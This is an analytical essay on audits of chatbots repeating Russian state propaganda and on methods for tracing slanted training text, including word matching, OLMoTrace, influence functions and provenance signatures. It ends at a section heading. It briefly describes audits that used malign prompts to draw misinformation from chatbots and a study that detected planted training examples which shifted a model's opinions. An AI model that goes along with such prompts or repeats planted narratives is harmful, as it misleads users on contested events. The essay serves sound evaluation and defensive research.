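The figure of a third comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The company's analysts picked 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, such as the claim that Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, in Ukraine. They put each story to ten chatbots in three ways: an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and a malign prompt meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 (33.6 per cent) repeated the story, 217 (48.2 per cent) debunked it and 82 (18.2 per cent) did neither, for example by saying there was too little context to judge.

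A third of the prompts were therefore deliberate attempts to make the chatbot produce misinformation. If we guess that 90 of those 150 attempts succeeded, the rate for the innocent and leading questions together would be 20 per cent. The analysts also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the story with only a warning to be cautious. That rule is defensible because readers may remember the story and forget the warning, but it raises the rate.

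People who quote the figure tend to leave out these details. *Russian Propaganda Infects AI Chatbots*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, presents it as how often chatbots repeat false narratives about Ukraine from Kremlin-backed operations. Most readers would take that as a general rate, but it covers only 15 stories, which analysts chose because they were false and the Pravda network had spread them.

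Two months later, NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a failure rate of 24 per cent for Pravda claims, which included answers that neither repeated nor debunked the claim. On the same basis, the March figure was 52 per cent, so the rate more than halved, though some of the fall could come from a different choice of claims. The 33.6 per cent reported in March is not comparable because it excluded answers that neither repeated nor debunked the claim.

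*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues, reports a much lower figure from a test that used some of the same questions. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) confirmed a false claim. Thirty-four (8 per cent) linked to a Pravda site, and most of those cast doubt on the claim.

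| Questions | Answers | With a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on well-known narratives, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 on details found only in Pravda stories, such as 13 supposed Pentagon laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the links better than grooming does, because successful grooming should produce links for every type of question. I think the two explanations are harder to separate than they suggest, because a network that set out to influence chatbots would also do best on subjects nobody else covers. The researchers reply that Pravda sites republish pro-Kremlin material of all kinds instead of aiming at gaps, but republishing that broadly will fill the gaps anyway.

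Data voids also explain the links to Pravda sites better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, yet it never linked to one of those sites. It may have found the claims elsewhere or made up its answers, and the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out invention.

The later audit got 5 per cent, compared with NewsGuard's 33.6, because it used no malign prompts, included some easier questions, and counted only answers that confirmed a claim. NewsGuard's report may also have lowered the figure. It had been online for about seven weeks by then and identified several of the stories as false, so a chatbot that searched for them could find a debunking that hadn't existed during NewsGuard's audit.

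The British think tank Demos ran a larger test in 2026. Miller, Perry and Devine, in *GEO for Geopolitics*, studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and now under American and EU sanctions. ("GEO" stands for generative engine optimisation, which means getting chatbots to use particular web pages.) According to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts about them in English, German and French for five models.

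Of the 3,000 answers they collected, 16.6 per cent endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims in some way, and 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate.

One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. A model should be able to flag a story like that as doubtful, so the 16.6 per cent figure looks bad. But few reliable outlets cover such stories, so a search may return little except pages from the foundation's own network. *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about invented stories roughly one time in six, but does not accept that this proves Russia designed the sites to manipulate AI.

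The 30.9 per cent may well include accurate but slanted answers, because an answer could leave out every false claim and still take its emphasis from the foundation. But the researchers defined the group by the lack of a warning about the source, so it could also include fair answers.

### Citing Russian sources

Other auditors look at the links a chatbot gives, which are easier to score than its prose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. The audit covered five topics: NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes. For each topic, the researchers wrote a neutral question, a biased one and a "malicious" one that demanded support for a fixed opinion. They wrote the 15 questions in English, translated them into Spanish, French, German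 and Italian, and put all five versions of each to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The "300 queries" in the report are therefore 15 questions asked 20 times each.

| Type of question | Example on recruitment | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Is Ukraine having trouble recruiting soldiers? | 11% |
| Biased | Given those troubles, when will Ukraine surrender? | 18% |
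| Malicious | A "journalist" wants examples of men forced off the street into the army | 24% |

Overall, 18 per cent of the answers in the ISD audit cited "state-attributed" sources, a category that covers official channels, state-controlled outlets such as RT, and sites with hidden links to the Russian state. Only two links led to the Pravda network. NewsGuard had found Pravda links in 56 of 450 answers, but its analysts had asked about Pravda's own stories, while ISD asked about the war in general.

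The language of the question made little difference. Twelve of the 60 answers in Spanish cited such sources, as did 12 of 60 in Italian, compared with nine of 60 in both French and German. The topic mattered more, and nearly a quarter of answers on recruitment cited them. Forced conscription in Ukraine is a real issue that independent journalists have also covered, so a Russian article on it could be accurate and still leave out why Ukraine needs soldiers.

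Counting links doesn't measure how a chatbot used the pages. An answer that quotes the Russian foreign ministry to explain Moscow's terms for peace counts the same as one that repeats a casualty figure from RT as fact. Like an exclusion list, a count of links can also miss Russian material on other sites, though the ISD analysts did find an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted and that ChatGPT cited in three languages.

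*SWARM* (2026) is a collection of 2,183 documents that four search engines returned for queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages. The researchers missed most of the documents that supported a narrative when they relied on a list of flagged outlets, because mainstream sites carried such documents too.

The rate an audit finds also depends on how many outlets it counts. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, audited chatbots' citations and defined "state-aligned" media as outlets that repeat a government's agenda and lack editorial independence (FDD, 2026). This definition covers many more outlets than a list of Kremlin sites, so rates based on the two aren't comparable.

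### Greene and Shapiro's 90,000 answers

Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro, who study political violence and propaganda at Princeton, ran by far the largest of these audits. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), they criticise earlier auditors for using few questions, not explaining how they chose them and ignoring how much a model's answers vary. They therefore automated the work. Their software samples documented Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news items about Ukraine, turns both into questions, puts the questions to the models and scores the answers on three separate measures:

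- whether the answer makes arguments that match a documented Kremlin narrative
- whether it presents the Kremlin's perspective on an event without context that corrects it
- whether it cites a known propaganda outlet.

In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) summarise results published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in December 2026. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. Fewer than 10 per cent of answers matched a Kremlin narrative, even when the question came from propaganda. The rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often.

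When models presented the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time, but a large minority of these answers may have included no correction at all. Such an answer can be entirely true and still mislead, for example by accurately reporting Russia's claim to have taken Volnoye without adding any context.

A different model did best on each measure. Gemini cited no Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. A single overall score would hide these differences. The Global Disinformation Index similarly found that Claude retrieved more Russian sites than Mistral but less often presented their claims as fact.

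Greene and Shapiro attribute the higher rates in earlier work mainly to its small scale. Small audits are imprecise. NewsGuard's figure of 33.6 per cent comes from 450 answers about only 15 stories. Its margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way if the answers were independent, and about 24 points if every answer about a given story came out the same, so the true margin is somewhere in between.

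An even smaller audit had only seven questions, so its percentages represent very few answers. Samokhodskyi's *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* describes the method, which tests models in English, Ukrainian and Russian. A Kyiv Independent article about the results reports that Alice, the assistant from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 per cent of its answers in Russian, or six out of seven.

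Still, Greene and Shapiro's complaint about opaque question selection seems to me stronger than the complaint about small samples. The choice of questions can explain why the earlier figures were mostly higher, whereas a small sample is about as likely to give a rate that is too low as one that is too high.

Their own average of just under 10 per cent doesn't show how the failures are distributed, and asking more questions wouldn't fix that. Models could fail about one time in ten on every question, or nearly always on a tenth of the questions and never on the rest. In the second case, nobody should trust a chatbot on the subjects those questions cover.

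### How the choice of questions sets the rate

The table puts the five main audits side by side.

| Audit | Questions | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false Pravda stories, three prompts each | Repeats the story | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13, some on well-known narratives | Confirms a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 on the war, in five languages | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
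| Miller and colleagues | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | Serves the organisation's aims | 16.6% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Matches a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

The auditors counted different things, but the choice of questions alone could produce a spread as wide as this. Imagine a model that repeats a false narrative on 60 per cent of questions in data voids and on 2 per cent of ordinary questions. If *s* is the share of an auditor's questions that fall in data voids, the overall rate is

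> 60*s* + 2(1 − *s*) per cent.

| Questions in data voids | Calculation | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten | 0.90 × 60 + 0.10 × 2 | 54% |
| Half | 0.50 × 60 + 0.50 × 2 | 31% |
| One in twenty | 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 2 | 5% |

The model is the same in every row. An auditor could correctly report 54 per cent or 5 per cent depending on the mix of questions, so either figure is of little use to a reader who doesn't know that mix.

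Question choice doesn't fully explain the difference between the audits. Even Greene and Shapiro's propaganda-based questions produced a rate below 10 per cent, far lower than NewsGuard's. Kremlin propaganda includes well-known narratives that many outlets have debunked, such as the one about American biological weapons laboratories, and a chatbot can handle those more easily than an obscure story about Truth Social. Differences in scoring and in the models probably explain some of the remaining gap.

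### Rare in ordinary use, serious where coverage is thin

Alyukov and colleagues argue that ordinary users are unlikely to see Kremlin disinformation in a chatbot, because a user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would then have to fail. They also warn that exaggerating the danger helps propagandists justify their budgets and can make people distrust good journalism.

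Sadeghi (2025), who edits NewsGuard's work on AI and foreign influence, writes in *AI and Data Voids* that chatbots are usually reliable on well-covered events, a more qualified view than NewsGuard's headline figures suggest. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. Several did worse when asked about Jepp Hansen, an invented Danish pilot who Russian state media said had died in a strike on Ukraine in January 2025. Almost nothing else about a pilot of that name existed online, so there was little to contradict the story.

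The two sides largely agree about when chatbots fail but disagree about how much it matters. Suppose people asked the imaginary model a million questions, 50,000 of them in data voids. It would repeat a false narrative in its answers to 30,000 of those questions and 19,000 of the other 950,000. Data voids would account for 5 per cent of the questions but about 60 per cent of the false answers. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the real proportions, so Alyukov and colleagues want the companies to publish aggregate data on what people ask.

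People who don't ask a chatbot will probably use a search engine, so a chatbot's failure rate should also be compared with that of search results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, and put all 30 to six popular chatbots in English. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

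Google objected that such questions are "rare" and don't represent normal use, which is fair for the average user. But one of the questions was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The people most likely to ask that have already seen the false story and half believe it, so it especially matters to them whether a chatbot corrects the premise or accepts it.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it was right from the start, analysed the premise or the sources accurately at some point, and reached the correct conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally because it attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It did not warn until the sixth paragraph that no government had confirmed the numbers.

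### Interested auditors and old models

Some auditors sell solutions to the problem they measure. NewsGuard offers AI developers a product called FAILSafe, which debunks false claims and helps track the websites that spread them. NewsGuard withheld its March results for individual chatbots from the public, saying the problem was systemic, and in May it offered results that named the chatbots to people who work at AI companies. Samokhodskyi invites readers of the method page to request a custom audit. Greene and Shapiro call for more support for independent tools like theirs, and their finding that earlier audits were unreliable strengthens their case.

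An auditor's interests do not make its figures wrong, but they are a reason to ask for the full list of questions and answers. NewsGuard took part in the NPR test, whose results were fairly good for chatbots and so not an obvious advertisement for FAILSafe. The AI companies also have interests, and they dismiss unfavourable tests as unrepresentative.

The age of the models also limits how well the audits' findings apply to today's chatbots. NewsGuard and Alyukov's team both tested GPT-4o, and Alyukov's team also tested Grok-2. Demos published its report in 2026 but used GPT-4.1 Mini. OpenAI says it has retired that model and had offered it only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly objected that Demos had tested a raw model instead of its finished product. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, calls the five "frontier AI models", but that label is too strong for GPT-4.1 Mini and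 Mistral Small 3.2.

Comparing old and new audits to measure progress is risky. Chatbots debunked 48 per cent of the stories in NewsGuard's March 2025 audit and, on a comparable measure, about 75 per cent in the NPR test. Chatbots have probably improved, but the NPR test had no malign prompts, covered fewer chatbots and used different stories.

Companies may also correct their answers to the questions an auditor publishes. Microsoft's search engine no longer generates AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR shared with the company, and Google has updated some of its responses. Repeating those queries now would show an improvement that might not extend to new false stories.

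Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same narratives and cited other Russian propaganda sites. An audit that counted only Pravda links would have missed the repeated narratives and the other propaganda sources.

### An accurate answer that passes

Most of the auditors' scoring rules would not flag a chatbot's answer about Crimea that resembled the referendum reply and cited only Reuters. Such an answer would dwell on turnout and voting procedure, as Russian outlets do in Li and colleagues' comparison.

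| What the auditor looks for | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A false claim from a list | Passes, because every statement is true |
| A link to a Russian state source | Passes, because the link is to Reuters |
| A match with a Kremlin narrative | Uncertain, because the answer never argues that Crimea chose freely |
| The Kremlin's perspective without correction | Fails, if the scorer notices whose perspective it is |

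Only Greene and Shapiro's measure of uncorrected perspectives has a good chance of detecting the answer, but the scorer still has to recognise a plain account of turnout and procedure as the Kremlin's perspective. This is much harder when the answer doesn't attribute that perspective to anyone.

Audits can also mark a fair answer as slanted. A chatbot asked whether NATO countries disagree about the war could describe real disagreements, link to an RT report alongside several others, and give a fair answer. A citation audit would count the RT link against it, and a scorer might also match the answer to the Kremlin narrative of a divided West. Audit scores alone therefore can't prove whether an answer is slanted or fair.

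Adding more narratives to an audit's list only partly helps. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* describes an Estonian benchmark that uses neutral, biased and malicious questions to cover 14 categories of propaganda, including Crimea's current status. It can test subjects that a list of recent hoaxes would miss. But its designers still started with themes they knew Russia was promoting, and a state can also slant its news about subjects that auditors haven't listed.

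Researchers who look at wording as well as claims find differences that the usual scores miss. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) examined models' answers about the war in Ukraine for features such as framing, emotional manipulation and the choice of place names. For instance, whether a chatbot calls a captured city Bakhmut or Artyomovsk can suggest whose account it is following. Models that seemed neutral on conventional tests had consistent leanings that persisted when the researchers changed the prompts.

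## Tracing slanted text to its source

Most audits would pass an answer like the referendum reply, because each of its statements is true. An investigator could instead try to trace its facts and wording to their sources. Tracing works on both true and false text, but it can't show that a text is slanted, since a TASS report can be fair and a Reuters report slanted.

| Method | What it needs | What it finds | What it misses |
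|---|---|---|---|
| Domain list | Web addresses of known outlets | Pages on those sites | Copies on other sites |
| Text matching | A collection of known state articles | Pages that share runs of words with them | Paraphrases and translations |
| Operator links | Hosting and registration records, page code | Other sites run by the same people | Copies on unrelated sites |
| Output attribution | A model's training data, sometimes also its weights | Training documents that resemble or may have influenced an answer | Facts the answer left out |

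### Lists of outlets

Li and colleagues built their list from State Media Monitor's record of each outlet's channels, newspapers and agencies. They had a language model suggest a web address for each, and checked every address by hand. The list has 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets in 173 countries. Software can compare it with the address of every page in a corpus, and anyone can check the result.

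Waight and colleagues used a list of sites to find out where official Chinese wording had ended up. They began with 12,986 mainland entries in a commercial news database and removed company sites, university sites and others that didn't carry general news. That left 3,383 news websites, to which they added government domains. Only 12.2 per cent of the documents that matched official wording came from these sites, so searching only these sites would find about 380,000 of the 3.1 million matches. The researchers probably missed some sites, so a fuller list would find somewhat more, but a list of state outlets would be unlikely to include the biotech company whose site supplied 1,892 matches.

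The list would also catch many pages that contain no traceable official wording, because 7.64 per cent of all the Chinese documents came from the same sites. The table applies both percentages to the whole collection. The results are approximate because some documents had no usable address.

| Chinese documents | On a listed site | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Match official wording | 0.38 million | 2.7 million |
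| Don't match | 14.1 million | 172 million |

A developer who deleted every page from the listed sites would lose about 38 documents for each one that matched, and most of the official wording would remain in the training data. The list includes commercial news sites, so a list limited to state outlets would discard fewer documents per match. Some of the 14.1 million documents may also be slanted without using scripted wording.

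Removing duplicates can make a list less effective. If 20 sites carry the same state report and the software keeps one copy, that copy may come from a site that isn't on the list.

### Matching the wording

Text matching starts from the articles themselves, so it doesn't matter who reposts them. Waight and colleagues' software compared documents by their overlapping five-word sequences. When two texts have the same number of different sequences, the score is simply the share they have in common. Take this sentence:

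> Crimea's parliament voted overwhelmingly to hold a referendum on joining Russia that month.

It has 13 words and therefore nine five-word sequences. Changing "referendum" to "vote" breaks five of them, and the score falls from 1 to 4/9, or 0.44. Changing "voted" to "chose" as well leaves only "on joining Russia that month" intact, and the score falls to 0.11. That is below the researchers' cut-off of 0.2, although the meaning has hardly changed.

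A whole article can still be traced after a few such edits, but a language model can reword every sentence in seconds. *LMLineage* (2026) measured the effect of this rewording on word-overlap scores. On 71 sentences, a score based on matching characters fell to about 0.05, while plagiarism software typically looks for about 0.51. Translated text is even harder to trace, because an English article and its German version share little except names and numbers. Translating the German back into English would help only if the translator happened to choose the original words.

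Software can also find paraphrases and translations by comparing texts by meaning, as search engines do. This is more useful for tracing lies than accurate news. If two sites falsely report that Zelensky owns a yacht, one probably got the story from the other or from a common source, because someone had to invent it. But two sites that report the opening of a bridge may each have sent their own reporter. The same unusual selection of facts in the same order would be better evidence of copying, but it could still be a coincidence.

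*InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) describes a way to search very large corpora for related wording. A language model suggests synonyms and associated terms, and the software looks for documents that combine them. An investigator could search for Crimea together with "rejoined", "reunified" or "returned to Russia". In a test on ordinary web pages, the expanded searches could in principle reach 85 per cent of the relevant documents, compared with 70 per cent without the expansions, but they also returned millions of irrelevant pages. Once the software had narrowed the results to 1,000, they contained only 39 per cent of the relevant documents. The tool works on a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens, which is too large for traditional search software, but it finds text about a subject regardless of who wrote it.

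### Sites with one operator

Investigators can also look for websites run by the same people. They start with a known site and search for others that share its server address, registration details, advertising account or distinctive page code. Each shared detail is some evidence of a link, and several together can be strong evidence. Bloomberg's reporters used a similar method on the sites in the Social Design Agency leak.

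Mapping a network extends the list of its known domains. DFRLab could count the Pravda network's pages in Common Crawl because CheckFirst had already mapped the network and maintains a public dashboard of its content. Mapping also complements text matching, because rewording or translating an article doesn't hide its site's link to the network.

Some links are misleading. Thousands of unrelated sites may share a hosting company's server or a popular template, so an investigator who relied on one detail could accuse an innocent publisher. Even a strong link identifies only an operator, and investigators need other evidence, such as a contract, to show that a government pays the operator. The method also doesn't help with the biotech company's pages, because a site can carry official wording without any connection to the state.

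### From an answer back to matching text

The methods so far trace pages. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, start from a chatbot's answer and look for its wording in the model's training data. Their tool works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the stretches made up of the rarest words, up to a number equal to 5 per cent of the answer's tokens.
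3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and combines results from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the question and answer.

The tool searches 3.2 billion documents and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. Users see the answer with the matching passages highlighted and the documents alongside. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes that the merging step can highlight a passage that doesn't appear in full anywhere in the corpus, and describes a version that checks for this.

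If an answer of about 450 tokens called Crimea's annexation a "reunification", OLMoTrace would keep 23 stretches of its text. It favours long stretches with unusual words, so it might well drop a short loaded phrase and keep the full name of a treaty. If it kept the phrase, the user would see at most ten of the perhaps thousands of pages containing it. If the answer left out Russian soldiers' role in the annexation, OLMoTrace would have no text to highlight for that omission.

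Small changes in wording also make tracing harder. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in longer pieces of code often kept OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first, because each new name interrupted the match.

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer. Anyone with a model's full training data could run such a tool, but the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude keep theirs private. For now it works on open models such as OLMo, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data.

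### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how a model's prediction would change if developers trained it again without a particular document. The usual formula is

> I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here *z* is the training document, *z′* is the answer and *L* is the loss, the penalty for a poor prediction. The gradient ∇L shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. A document gets a high score if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. *H* describes how the loss curves as the weights change. For a language model, *H* is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

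*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three approximations on small models. The researchers trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that carried certain facts or grammatical patterns. If only the first model learned a fact, the removed sentences were its likely source, and a good method should rank them near the top. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences were of the right kind. For facts, the best result was 35 per cent in one corpus and 26 per cent in the other.

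Many of the other highly ranked sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. The researchers warn that mistakes like these could lead to "unwarranted blame". A newspaper could be accused of slanting a chatbot's answer about Crimea because it had mentioned Crimea often.

Part of their method was to rank sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct statement and on an incorrect but otherwise identical one. The same ranking might work for slanted wording, with "Crimea rejoined Russia" and "Crimea was annexed by Russia" as the two statements, but nobody seems to have tried this.

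Influence scores can also change when developers repeat the training. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small image classifier twice, changing only the order of two examples, and the influence score of one dropped from high to much lower. Their alternative tests whether removing a document changes the model more than random variation between training runs would. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reliably found planted examples that had shifted the model's opinions. This is encouraging because opinions are closer to slant than facts such as capital cities are. But the examples were in the model's post-training data, which is much smaller than a pretraining corpus.

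*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tries to trace a general trait instead of a single answer. Ordinary influence functions tend to pick out documents with similar wording, so the researchers looked for documents that strengthen a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with a trait, such as flattery. They tested this on material such as bad medical advice. If a reliable pattern existed for favouring a government, the method might find articles that promote that government even when their wording differs.

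Computing time is a serious obstacle. Scoring 1,000 examples took the researchers 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions and 57 seconds with their fastest shortcut. At those speeds, scoring Li and colleagues' 118 million state media articles would take more than four years with the ordinary method or about 11 weeks with the shortcut, though a company could divide the work among many machines.

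Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that adding up the scores for single documents doesn't give the combined effect of a large group. This matters for state news, which probably affects a model through thousands of similar articles, none of which makes much difference alone.

### What a signed article proves

Publishers can also record provenance from the start. The best-known system is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A publisher's software attaches a record of how a file was made and edited, computes a digital fingerprint of the content and signs both with a private key. A reader's software can then check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since.

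If RT signed a video about the Crimean referendum, the signature could prove that RT issued it and that nobody had altered it afterwards. The record could also list the edits RT's software had logged. Neither could show that RT's account was fair or that the producer had decided not to film the soldiers, so the referendum reply could still carry a valid signature.

Signatures help more against impersonation, such as a fake site that copies the look of a real newspaper, than they do with training data. Publishers use the standard mainly for images, video and audio, and the software that extracts plain text from web pages would normally discard a signature. A missing signature proves nothing, because most honest publishers don't sign their articles. A company could sign its chatbot's answers, but the signature would identify only the chatbot, not the articles that shaped its answers.

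### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Act allows the Commission to impose fines from August 2026.

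In the template, developers have to name the large public datasets they used, describe their own web crawling, and list the top 10 per cent of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content collected. Smaller companies can list fewer.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires less detail. Developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers the sources or owners, approximate size, types of data, collection dates and whether the data include copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. The law doesn't require a list of websites, so a developer could comply without naming any state outlets.

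The European list is more promising. RT and TASS publish so much that they would probably appear in the top 10 per cent of domains in any broad crawl that included them. But a developer that took its web text from Common Crawl could name that dataset instead, and readers would learn only what might have been in the model's training data. A list of domains also doesn't show how much text each site supplied on a subject or which sites repost state news, so readers would have no reason to suspect the biotech company's site if it appeared there.

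Ceron and colleagues want policymakers to require more transparency about training data. One useful rule would have developers run text matching on their own corpora and publish the results by language and topic. The public could then see what share of a model's Chinese training text about Xi Jinping repeats official wording, without the company having to release the text.

### Removing the text

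Developers who find state text can remove it, reduce its weight or label it. Removal is the simplest option, but the share of training data lost depends heavily on the language. The table shows how much of each language's text would disappear from the corpora that Li and colleagues searched.

| Language | If all state media go | If only controlled outlets go |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
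| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| English, 2025 | 0.19% | 0.18% |

Even in Uyghur, more than four fifths of the pages would remain. But those pages include shops, forums and badly translated text, so the loss of well-edited writing about public affairs would probably be much greater than the table suggests. The model might then write worse Uyghur and give worse answers about the places where people speak it.

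Developers also have to decide which governments' media to remove. A general rule, such as removing every outlet that State Media Monitor labels as controlled, would exclude 4.6 million English pages from Singapore, 3.8 million from South Africa and 3.6 million from Qatar, the home of Al Jazeera. Together that is more than the 10.6 million from Russia and China. Many developers would want to keep Al Jazeera and drop RT, perhaps for good reasons, but they would then be judging governments instead of applying one rule to all of them. The label also covers Radio Free Asia, so applying it to Uyghur text could remove reporting that challenges China's account.

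Removing text from the training data does not reliably remove what a model learns from it. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, a model trained on the full text learned about 660 of the facts tested. For a second model, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. That model still got about 60 per cent of those facts right, presumably from indirect clues or missed sentences. Slant that runs through many sources would probably be at least as hard to remove.

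Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment on toxic language in which removing the most influential 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Removing half reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising small clusters of harmful words during training worked far better. A developer might be able to penalise loaded verbs in the same way, but could not use this method on facts that the text omits.

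### Reducing its weight or labelling it

Developers can keep state articles but train on them less often. If 24 per cent of the documents about a disputed island repeat one government's wording, counting each of those as a quarter of a document would reduce their share to about 7 per cent. The model could still learn the government's position, which it needs in order to explain the dispute.

A limit on near-identical copies would have a similar effect without anyone having to choose between governments. It would apply to a Chinese script in 30 newspapers, an American press release on 30 websites and the same TASS page saved four times. Developers would need to test the limit, since removing too many repeats can make a model worse.

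Labels would keep the most information. A developer could put the publisher's name and its relation to the state at the top of each article before training. The model might then learn that "rejoined" is how Russian state outlets describe what happened in Crimea, not the ordinary word for it. *DebugLM* (2026) uses provenance tags in training so that a model can indicate which dataset an answer draws on. It was tested on a handful of distinct datasets, and telling hundreds of news outlets apart would be much harder. No one has tested whether labels make answers about politics less slanted.

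Labels based only on a domain list could mislead. Articles on Xinhua's own site would carry a warning, while the 2.7 million matching documents elsewhere would look independent by comparison. Text matching could extend the labels to many of those pages, with a note that a passage also appears in a state news report. The note would be accurate even if nobody knew who had copied whom.

Whether to remove slanted text, label it or give it a lower weight depends on what information it adds. Pravda sites mostly repost articles available from their original publishers, so a model would lose little information if those copies were removed. Removing Radio Free Asia's or China's Uyghur-language reports could take away information that no other source in the language provides, so labeling them or giving them a lower weight seems better.

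## How to measure slant when every statement is true

Fact-checkers usually score a chatbot's answer by dividing the number of false statements by the number checked. The referendum reply gets 0 out of 4, a perfect result. Its omission of the soldiers can't count against it, because the calculation includes only statements in the answer. Adding true but one-sided statements can even improve a score. If one statement in four is false, the error rate is 25 per cent, and four more true sentences about the Crimean bridge would cut it to 12.5 per cent.

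To detect slant, an auditor has to compare a model's answer with something else, such as a list of facts it could have included or the same model's answer about another country. Researchers have built several such measures, mostly for American politics or invented scenarios.

### Counting what an answer leaves out

The most direct measure starts with a list of relevant facts that reviewers agree on before they see any answers. Suppose they agree on ten facts about a disputed territory, five favouring each side, and a chatbot correctly states four that favour one side and one that favours the other.

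> Error rate = 0/5 = 0
>
> Imbalance = (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6

The imbalance runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the answer covers both sides equally. An answer that gives one fact from each side and an answer that gives all ten facts both score 0, so auditors should also report the number of facts.

The score treats all facts as equally important. If the list consisted of the eight sentences in the two replies about Crimea, the referendum reply would score 1 and the UN reply −1, so they would count as equally slanted. But the fact about the soldiers matters more than the one about the bridge, because it changes the meaning of the vote. Reviewers could give it three times the weight of any other fact, but they would then have to defend that number too.

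Someone also has to decide whether an answer includes a fact, which is hard when the answer only hints at it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes an alternative for summaries, where the auditor has the source text. Its software alters one fact in the source and measures how much the model's support for the same summary changes. If the support hardly changes, the summary probably left that fact out. The method could help with answers based on retrieved news, but it needs the probabilities a model assigns to words, which many commercial chatbots don't provide.

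### Order, emphasis and tone

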